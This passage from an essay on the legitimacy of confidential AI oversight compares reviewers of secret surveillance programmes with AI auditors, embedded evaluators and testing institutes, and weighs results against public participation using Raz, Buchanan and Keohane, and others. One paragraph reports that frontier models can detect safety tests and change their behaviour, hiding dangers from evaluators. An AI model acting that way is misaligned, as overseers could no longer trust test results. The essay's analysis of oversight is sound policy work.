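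Control over staff can have a similar effect. In May 2025 the committee's chairman, Lord Beamish, complained publicly that it had too few staff and that the Cabinet Office, part of the government it was supposed to scrutinise, controlled them.

### Access and competence

A reviewer's access is inadequate if it cannot question the people involved. In 2018 the British committee ended an inquiry into the mistreatment of detainees early because the government would not let it question intelligence officers who had worked on the operations. It published its findings and explained why it had stopped. The explanation was useful evidence because readers could see which gaps the government had caused.

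The court that approved the American phone programme had independent judges and access to secret applications, but it heard only from the government's lawyers. Former judges told the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board that hearing one side was fine for individual warrants, but that they would decide better on whole programmes if they also heard opposing views. At a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing, published as *The Report of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2015), Senator Richard Blumenthal complained that the judge who first approved the programme in 2006 had written no opinion explaining why. The Board recommended giving the court more technical help and a panel of outside lawyers to argue for privacy.

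AI evaluation probably demands more specialist knowledge than reading phone records. A reviewer who sees that a model failed a test of a dangerous capability has to know whether the testers tried hard enough to make it succeed. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares nine auditing regimes, from nuclear cybersecurity to medical software, and gives what it calls a rough estimate that public bodies may need hundreds of employees to audit advanced AI in a large jurisdiction. Still, CAISSI's $10 million a year would pay for only 40 people at $250,000 each, even if none of it went to computers.

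### The right to publish, and to disagree

A reviewer with secret material has to let someone check its report before publication. The Board submitted its report to a classification review, which Medine said did not affect its analysis or recommendations. It also showed the intelligence agencies its draft passages on the phone programme's effectiveness so they could correct factual errors, but it did not show them its conclusions. An overseer under review should likewise be able to point out mistakes but not negotiate the conclusions.

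The British committee had less control over when it published. It sent its report on Russian interference to the prime minister in October 2019, but the government did not clear it before the December election. The report came out in July 2020. A reviewer should be able to publish after a fixed period unless officials identify particular passages that would do harm.

Published dissents help readers see how much of a verdict depends on who wrote it. The Board's five members agreed on ten of its twelve recommendations, including greater openness about the surveillance court, but split three to two along party lines over ending the phone programme. Senator Chuck Grassley noted at the hearing that the majority's legal conclusion contradicted the Justice Department, 15 judges of the surveillance court and two of the three ordinary trial judges who had considered the question.

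Most of those authorities had considered whether the programme was lawful, which is a different question from whether it had stopped any attacks. Reviewers could avoid confusing the two by voting on each finding separately. Readers would then know whether the minority disputed the facts, the law or how much to give up for a little more security.

### How AI's reviewers measure up

Most bodies that now examine AI developers oversee them directly rather than review other overseers. But the public depends on these bodies in the same way, because they have seen material that it has not. The table compares some of them with the Board as it was in 2014.

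| Body | Who chooses it | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| The American Board in 2014 | The president, with the Senate's consent | Classified files, briefings and demonstrations | Its verdict and dissents, after a classification review |
| Auditors under the White House accord | The developer | The developer's internal controls | The accord does not require publication |
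| Board committees under the accord | The developer | The auditors' reports | The accord does not require publication |
| Embedded evaluators | The developer, by agreement | Potentially, work as it happens | Whatever the agreement allows |
| CAISSI | The administration | Models that developers share | Whatever the administration allows |

Stein and colleagues' survey of auditing research suggests that auditors chosen by the company they audit tend to be lenient so that it will hire them again, and auditors hired by AI developers have the same incentive. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in an experiment with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013. The factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them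 from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings, the auditors reported more truthfully and the factories polluted less.

The accord's signatories could copy most of this by paying into a common fund and letting someone else assign the auditors. Random assignment would be harder, since few firms have the expertise and some also do other work for the developers. Stein and colleagues propose that public bodies run the tests most critical to safety themselves, especially those that require access to a model's internal workings, and leave audits of governance and security mostly to private firms. Their case studies describe how existing regimes divide the work but do not measure which division works best.

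The accord's board committees are supposed to be independent, but they belong to the company. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, suggest stronger protections: funding the company cannot take back, fixed and staggered terms, removal only for cause, and published reasons for decisions. Both sit on the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its decisions about what people may post, and which has issued more than 200 decisions that bind the company. They criticise Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose appointees now hold most of Anthropic's board seats, because its governing agreement is secret, its trustees serve for only a year and shareholders can override it. The design they recommend is much like their own board's, but outsiders can at least read that board's decisions and judge the reasoning.

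Embedded evaluators would work inside a developer for an outside organisation. Anthropic committed to accepting them in September 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. An evaluator who watches training and testing could notice a failed test that never reached a final report. But evaluators who need the company's permission to stay may hesitate to embarrass it. To help with this, their employer could publish a short statement every three months on whether the developer had refused any request for access. The statement need not reveal what the evaluator had asked to see. Evaluators may also come to share their hosts' assumptions after a year in the same offices, and rotating them would help with that.

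CAISSI does not depend on developers for its budget, but it has a similar problem because it is close to the White House, which has already halted most of its publications. A favourable CAISSI verdict on an American model would be hard to interpret if the public did not know whether an unfavourable one could have been published. ABC News contrasts the centre with the federal road safety agency, whose researchers crash cars into walls and share the results with the public.

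### How much assurance an audit gives

Even an honest and independent auditor can be deceived by a developer. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the first level, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides and can mainly judge a particular system. At the second, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. At the fourth and highest, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

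Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They do not think the third and fourth are feasible yet. So for now, an auditor who finds nothing wrong cannot rule out that the company hid something important. If the accord's auditors had to print the assurance level on the first page, readers would be less likely to mistake a limited check for a thorough one.

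The proposal also covers the other conditions. Auditors could examine training processes, governance records and the model's internal workings, and interview staff. They would disclose financial ties to the company and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Because models change quickly, the auditors' conclusions would expire automatically when an important assumption no longer held. Companies and auditors could publish a summary or a redacted version, while the full report would go to the board, the executives and in some cases a regulator.

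This only partly meets the publication condition, because a company that helps prepare the summary can influence which findings the public reads. A regulator with the full report could compare it with the summary and announce whether the summary was fair. Some of the proposal's many co-authors work for AI evaluation organisations, which would gain from a larger auditing market. Their recommendations therefore need careful examination, though the people who know most about auditing AI will usually have some connection to it.

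### Who judges the reviewer?

Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They model it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American companies. It could catch auditors who skipped tests or copied a company's claims. But the public would then need to know whether the auditor of auditors was any good, and another body above it would raise the same question.

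Adding a second reviewer at the same level is often better than adding one above the first. If two reviewers each endorse 80 per cent of effective overseers and 20 per cent of ineffective ones, and they work independently, two endorsements together have a likelihood ratio of 16. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the second reviewer copies the first, the ratio falls to 6. The reviewers should therefore choose their own files and finish their reports before they compare notes.

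A panel appointed by Obama also reviewed the American phone programme. It reported in December 2013 that the phone records had not been essential to preventing attacks, and that investigators could readily have obtained the information with conventional court orders. The Board reached much the same view a month later. Their agreement is reassuring, especially since Obama, who chose the panel, had defended the programme. But it is weaker evidence than agreement between two entirely separate investigations, because both reviewers depended on the same agencies for their information.

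Another reply is to let an overseer's opponents choose some of the reviewers. Suppose a hostile reviewer endorses 50 per cent of effective overseers and 5 per cent of ineffective ones, while a friendly reviewer endorses 95 per cent of effective overseers and 50 per cent of ineffective ones.

| Verdict | Hostile reviewer | Friendly reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Endorses the overseer | 10 to 1 in its favour | 1.9 to 1 in its favour |
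| Rejects the overseer | 1.9 to 1 against it | 10 to 1 against it |

People learn most from a reviewer whose conclusion goes against their own inclination. Leahy had criticized the NSA's claims, so his conclusion from the classified list that the surveillance had some value was stronger evidence than Rogers's praise.

Developers may oppose an AI overseer as too strict, and people worried about catastrophe may oppose it as too lenient. Each group could nominate one reviewer with a security clearance, and a parliamentary committee could appoint a third. If the developers' nominee agreed that the overseer had found a real danger, and the other group's nominee agreed that the developer had removed it, the public could be fairly confident that both findings were true.

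The arrangement has risks. More people would know the secrets, and a reviewer from a campaign group might leak something that seemed urgent. Reviewers may also come to value their access and stop criticising, and their former allies could not tell whether they had learned something reassuring or become afraid to speak out. If the nominees always side with whoever nominated them, the public learns little beyond who that was, although any fact they all accept still counts as evidence.

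The public can also test reviewers occasionally. If reviewers have agreed to such tests in general, an inspector general could add an invented success to an overseer's file without warning and see whether the reviewer questions it. Governments can also release old files once the danger has passed, so that historians can compare a reviewer's verdict with the evidence the reviewer saw. Neither check requires an endless chain of reviewers, but both need a government that will eventually let outsiders see what the reviewer saw.

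## Can good results justify an overseer whose results the public cannot judge?

Good results can give people a reason to keep a confidential overseer, but they do not by themselves give it a right to people's compliance. A sceptic might go further and argue that such an overseer could never be legitimate because of its results:

1. An overseer has output legitimacy only if its results serve the people it affects.
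2. The public cannot know a confidential overseer's results.
3. So a confidential overseer cannot have output legitimacy.

If an overseer's legitimacy depends on hidden results, it follows only that outsiders cannot tell whether the overseer is legitimate. The overseer may still be legitimate, just as a bridge whose safety depends on its steel may be safe even though the drivers who cross it know nothing about steel. To conclude that hidden results cannot justify an overseer, the sceptic also has to show that results count towards legitimacy only when the people affected can judge them, and philosophers disagree about that.

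The claim that the public cannot know the results is also too strong, since people can learn something from a delegated reviewer's verdict or a published test score. The disagreement is clearest when they learn nothing.

### Two overseers with the same public record

Two hypothetical testing institutes work in similar countries. For ten years they have had the same budget and published the same vague annual letter, and neither country has had a catastrophe. Staff at one institute found a dozen serious dangers in new models and persuaded developers to remove them. Staff at the other ran a few easy tests and filed the results. No outsider has seen either institute's files.

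The public evidence is the same for both, so it gives a reasonable citizen no grounds for trusting one more than the other. Their sociological legitimacy should therefore be equal. It is less obvious whether they have an equal right to authority.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Problem of Authority* (2006), asked what could justify submitting to someone else's will. He thought of authority as a service to the people under it. Placani (2021) sets out Raz's two main conditions in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. People must be more likely to do what they already have reason to do if they follow the authority than if they rely on their own judgement. Getting the decision right must also be more important than making it oneself.

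Placani gives the example of a yacht club whose board bans inflatable toys from the marina. The members want a well-run marina, the board can weigh the risks better than they can, and few members care about making this decision themselves. The members therefore have reason to follow the rule without weighing the risks again.

Only the effective institute seems to pass this test. Developers already have reason to avoid causing a disaster, and following the effective institute's advice, unlike the idle institute's, makes them more likely to avoid one. If Raz's two conditions were enough, the effective institute would have authority even if no one outside it knew how good it was.

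But Raz also required that whether an authority meets the conditions "can be known to its subjects". Otherwise people who obey the right body do so by luck. A citizen who trusts the effective institute based on the public evidence would have trusted the idle one too. Placani takes Raz to mean that people must be able to find out through reasonable inquiry, even if they have not yet inquired. The effective institute might therefore have authority if a citizen could learn about its work from a reviewer's report, but not if secrecy would defeat every inquiry.

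The answer also depends on whose compliance the institute wants. A developer told to repair a model can see the findings and repeat the attack, so it can know the institute's advice is good. The public relies on the institute's clearance without seeing the findings or the attack. On Raz's view, the institute could have authority over the developer before it had any over the public.

Even the institute's staff may not know how well they are doing. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) cites evidence that frontier models can detect safety tests with nearly 80 per cent accuracy and change their behaviour when they do. The staff would know about the dozen dangers they found, but not about any that the models' behaviour during tests had hidden. So if the institute published its files, the public could see how hard the staff had looked but might still not know how safe the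 models were.

### Whether hidden facts can make an overseer legitimate

Someone might reply that hidden facts do affect legitimacy. A police force that tortures prisoners loses some of its right to authority, even if nobody could discover the torture. By the same reasoning, hidden successes might increase legitimacy.

The two cases differ because torture wrongs its victims whether or not anyone else knows about it, whereas an overseer that claims authority asks people to do something, such as delay a product or rely on its clearance. Those people need a reason they can act on.

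*The Intransparency of Political Legitimacy* describes a similar objection by the philosopher Fabienne Peter to theories that make legitimacy depend on the facts alone. On such theories, a decision could be legitimate even if nobody could judge that it was. Legitimacy of this kind would not help a parliament decide which of the two institutes should have the power to block releases.

Buchanan and Keohane point out that it may be very hard for outsiders to tell whether an institution solves the problems it exists to solve, but much easier to tell whether it withholds the information they would need to judge. They therefore treat openness as a stand-in for qualities that outsiders cannot check directly. By this standard, people should presume that neither institute is legitimate yet. The effective one could overturn that presumption with evidence the idle one could not produce, such as a dozen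 repairs confirmed by an outside reviewer.

This seems harsh on the effective institute, which may have saved many lives and may have needed secrecy to do it. If people withdrew support from both institutes, they would lose the effective one's protection. Buchanan and Keohane allow for something like this. They accept that in extraordinary circumstances an institution could be legitimate without meeting all their substantive criteria. This might be so if there were no feasible alternative, if doing without the institution would be bad enough, and if people had reason to believe that it could and would correct its faults.

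An AI overseer could appeal to the same exception to excuse its secrecy. In the earlier example, the yearly risk is 1 per cent with an effective overseer and 2 per cent with an idle one. Someone who thinks an institute is equally likely to be either would put the expected risk at 1.5 per cent. Closing the institute would raise that to 2 per cent, so keeping it could be sensible even though nobody can tell whether it works. But Buchanan and Keohane would also have people compare the institute with other feasible institutions. If a more open overseer could reduce the risk just as much, the secretive one could not claim that there was no alternative.

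On Placani's account, people can accept a claim without believing it if they think there is enough reason to act as if it were true. She argues that Raz's main condition gives people a reason to treat an authority as legitimate but not necessarily to believe that it is. Whether or not this refutes Raz, a member of parliament could reasonably take that attitude toward a confidential institute. They could vote to fund it for another year, in case it is the effective one, and still refuse it the power to block releases.

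### Whether results can make up for missing consent

Even if a reviewer everyone trusts confirmed that an institute had prevented several disasters, people might still object that nobody had asked them. A neighbour who secretly repairs the brakes on your car may save your life, but that does not give him the right to take the car whenever he thinks it needs attention.

The philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of non-domination, which Rost uses, explains part of the objection. On this view, nobody should have uncontrolled power to interfere in others' lives, so people need a practical way to challenge, review and override decisions that affect them. An institute could make excellent decisions and still fail this test if nobody could contest them.

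If results and participation can partly make up for each other, as Schmidt thinks, a good enough record might overcome the objection. With a confidential overseer, though, people would give up their say in exchange for results they cannot inspect, whereas people who leave interest rates to a central bank can at least watch prices.

Careful procedure, such as strict rules on conflicts of interest, can be evidence about an overseer's results, though Schmidt warns against treating it as a substitute for results or participation. If outside experts have approved an institute's test methods, its tests are more likely to find dangers, so people have some reason to expect better results. That would help people tell the effective institute from the idle one, but it would not give the public a say.

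Rondel argues in *Raz on Authority and Democracy* that the soundness of democratic decisions cannot fully explain their authority, and that the moral quality of democratic procedures must be part of the explanation. If so, an overseer with a perfect record would still lack something that an elected body has. Whether results can outweigh participation, and under what conditions, is far from settled. Karlsson-Vinkhuyzen (2016) lists it as a matter for further study in *Legitimacy*, a review of research on the concept.

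Developers formally consent to the American and British reviews, but their consent does not settle whether the reviews are legitimate either. Buchanan and Keohane note that consent generally has to be substantially voluntary to make an institution legitimate, and they doubt that a weak country's membership of the World Trade Organization is voluntary enough when staying out would be so costly. The consent of a developer that joins a review for fear of an export ban is doubtful for the same reason.

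Even developers that willingly accept an overseer may have agreed to very little. Karlsson-Vinkhuyzen mentions that some companies may regard the UN Global Compact, a voluntary code of business conduct, as legitimate only because nobody can enforce it. A developer that accepts a voluntary overseer only because it cannot enforce its rules has not agreed to one that can block its products.

The public's consent is indirect. Buchanan and Keohane describe how the chain of delegation from voters to officials can grow so long that the popular will has only a nominal effect on how officials use their power. In the American review, voters choose a president, the president signs an order, and the director of the NSA uses a threshold the voters may not see to decide which models count. People in other countries use the same models but are not part of this chain.

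### How citizens weigh results against participation

Surveys can show what makes people accept authority, though not who has a right to it. In 2017 the Pew Research Center asked people in 38 countries about different ways of governing. A median of 49 per cent thought it would be good for experts, rather than elected officials, to make decisions according to what they thought best for the country. The medians were 78 per cent for representative democracy and 66 per cent for direct votes by citizens on major issues. People could approve of more than one system, and many evidently approved of both expert rule and voting.

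Peter Esaiasson and colleagues argued in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (2019) that results matter much more than procedure to whether people are willing to accept a decision. Across many experiments, the strongest influence by far was whether people liked the decision. Fair procedures helped, but democratic governments could achieve relatively little with them.

Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte and Jonas Tallberg found a more even balance in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (2019). In their survey experiment in four countries, about organisations dealing with the economy, security and climate change, both how an organisation made decisions and how well it performed affected people's confidence in it. Much of the difference between the two studies may come from what they asked about, since someone can dislike a particular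 decision and still have confidence in the organisation that made it.

Neither study shows that people would support a confidential overseer because it worked. In experiments of this kind, researchers tell participants what was decided or how well an organisation performs, but the public does not have that information about a confidential overseer. People can also like bad decisions. Developers and their customers, for example, might welcome every clearance from the idle institute because it would never delay a product.

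### Who decides what counts as a good result

The two institutes were easy to compare because one prevented disasters and the other did nothing. Real overseers also have to decide how much delay is worth a given reduction in risk, and people can disagree about that even when they agree on every fact.

Suppose that longer reviews would reduce the yearly risk of a catastrophe from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent, but would cost the country £2 billion a year in delayed benefits. The longer reviews are worth the money only if a catastrophe would be worse than losing £1 trillion, which is £2 billion divided by 0.002. A citizen who considers a catastrophe as bad as losing £500 billion would prefer the shorter reviews, and one who considers it as bad as losing £5 trillion would prefer the longer ones. The institute could not settle this disagreement by more testing, because the citizens disagree about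 how bad a catastrophe would be.

People also disagree about who should control the technology. If an institute allowed only two large companies to release frontier models, it would have fewer models to test and might prevent more disasters, but those companies would gain a great deal of power over everyone else. Someone who fears concentrated power might reasonably accept a somewhat higher risk of disaster to avoid that. A year without a catastrophe would look like a success under either policy.

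Judging any institution by its results is difficult because, as Karlsson-Vinkhuyzen writes, what people see as a public benefit depends on their ideology and beliefs. For instance, their view of the World Trade Organization's results depends on what they assume about the benefits of trade. She also notes that governance tends to lose legitimacy when it makes inequality worse. An AI overseer would face complaints about inequality if it cleared a model that mostly benefited banks but made attacks on hospitals easier.

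Like Scharpf, the political scientist Jens Steffek thinks output legitimacy requires more than effectiveness. He argues that an international organisation's results must also serve the public interest, which means it has to keep powerful factions in check, protect human rights and make well-informed decisions. But someone has to define the public interest, and if an overseer's experts do so in private, they choose the standard by which they will later claim success.

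The political scientist Daniel Mügge, cited by Karlsson-Vinkhuyzen, argues that expertise cannot be a criterion for legitimacy because nobody can objectively define whose knowledge and opinions should count. That goes too far for some of an AI overseer's work. Virologists can judge better than ministers whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, because that is a factual question. But they have no special authority over how much risk of a pandemic people should accept in return for faster medical research.

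Raz's theory allows the same division of labour. People have good reason to defer to experts on whether a model is dangerous, since getting the answer right matters more than working it out for themselves. They have less reason to defer on how much danger to accept, because many people care about having a say. Placani adds that people may be unable to compare the value of a better decision with the value of deciding for themselves. In that case, they could not tell whether Raz's conditions had been met.

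Buchanan and Keohane think people should be able to dispute what an institution is accountable for, and to whom. They write that the World Bank has traditionally been highly accountable, but to its largest donors. An AI overseer could similarly answer every question from a minister and several developers while ignoring the people who bear the risk. Those people would need enough information to check whether the overseer was achieving its goal and to argue that the goal was wrong.

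### Deciding in public what to keep secret

In *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), the political theorist Dennis Thompson observed that some policies would fail if officials carried them out in public, but that citizens cannot hold officials to account for policies they know nothing about. He argued that officials may keep a policy secret only if the decision to keep it secret is public and open to challenge. Drivers, for example, can debate whether the police should use unmarked cars without knowing which cars are unmarked.

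A legislature could do the same for an AI overseer. It could openly set rules that keep methods for extracting weapons advice secret, make the number of reviews public, and release most findings after a year. Citizens who objected could campaign against the rules without seeing the secrets.

California's SB 53 comes fairly close to satisfying Thompson's principle, because legislators set its redaction rules in public. The American review satisfies it only in part. The published order announced that the benchmarks and the threshold would be secret, so people could object to that secrecy, but officials decided in private to withhold the framework as well.

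The public may authorise too much secrecy because officials have exaggerated a danger, and the evidence that would correct the exaggeration may itself be secret. A public vote for secrecy would make it more legitimate, but would not help anyone tell the effective institute from the idle one.

### Rost's ratings of existing arrangements

Rost rated six arrangements on six qualities as strong, adequate, strained or failing. For legitimacy, Rost asked whether officials publicly justify their decisions in terms that the people subject to them could reasonably accept. For accountability, Rost asked whether an independent body can get information, demand explanations and impose consequences. The table gives these two ratings and the rating for non-domination.

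| Arrangement | Legitimacy | Accountability | Non-domination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms used in American criminal sentencing | Strained | Strained | Strained |
| FDA regulation of medical devices that use AI | Adequate | Strong | Adequate |
| EU AI Act | Strained | Strained | Strained |
| International nuclear inspections, as a model for AI | Adequate | Strong | Strained |
| UK AI Security Institute | Strained | Adequate | Strained |
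| Frontier developers' voluntary commitments | Failing | Failing | Failing |

The British institute did fairly well on accountability because it publishes reports and answers to a parliamentary committee. Its legitimacy was "strained" partly because ministers created it without legislation and its mandate changed twice in 15 months. Developers' commitments failed on legitimacy because the developers themselves choose the standards, run the tests and interpret the results.

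Rost considers the EU AI Act the most democratically authorised AI law but still calls its legitimacy strained, partly because technical bodies turn terms such as "fairness" into detailed standards without the same democratic approval. Rost rates the FDA higher because device makers have to show, with evidence that any qualified person can review, that their products are safe and effective. An AI overseer could not always publish such evidence, but it could show the evidence to reviewers it had not chosen.

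Rost's legitimacy ratings do not measure how much harm an arrangement prevents, so the effective and idle institutes, whose public letters are identical, would presumably get the same rating. Rost also made the ratings alone, using a framework Rost had developed. Rost acknowledges that another rater could reasonably disagree about borderline cases, and that six cases cannot show whether the low ratings are due to more capable AI or to younger, weaker institutions. Rost did not rate the American review or the White House accord.

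### Public mandates, time limits and renewal

These arguments support giving a confidential overseer a public mandate, even if one thinks good results matter most. A legislature can state which harms the overseer should prevent, how much delay is acceptable and what may stay secret. The mandate would give the public an indirect say and reviewers a standard to apply. It would not show that the overseer was meeting the standard, so it should not give the overseer indefinite authority.

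Buchanan and Keohane think the consent of democratic states should be ongoing. One possibility they mention is requiring states to reaffirm an institution's founding treaty periodically. A national legislature could similarly let an overseer's powers expire every four years unless it voted to renew them. The overseer would then have to make its case on a fixed date, even if its critics had not found a scandal to get legislators' attention.

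Requiring legislators to renew an overseer's powers every four years would achieve little if they relied on the absence of a catastrophe in that time, which is very weak evidence that the overseer is effective. Suppose they instead renewed its powers only when a reviewer endorsed it, and the reviewer endorsed 80 per cent of effective overseers and 20 per cent of idle ones. If each verdict were independent of the last, an idle overseer would keep its powers for an average of five years, compared with 50 if the public waited for a catastrophe.

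The rule would also remove good overseers by mistake, so an effective one would last 20 years on average instead of 100. A legislature could reduce this loss by asking for a second review before refusing renewal.

Section 215, the law behind the American phone records programme, shows how much renewal depends on what people know. Congress extended it in 2010 and 2011, when the public did not know about the programme. By the time it next expired, in June 2015, people could read the leaks and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's report, and Congress ended bulk collection. Each expiry date forced a vote, but the public could not judge what its representatives were voting on until 2015.

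An expiry date could also leave a country with no overseer if legislators failed to agree on renewal, and developers who disliked strict reviews would have a reason to lobby for delay. To avoid this, the law could let testing continue after a failed renewal. It could still require new leadership and end the overseer's power to withhold its old files from reviewers.
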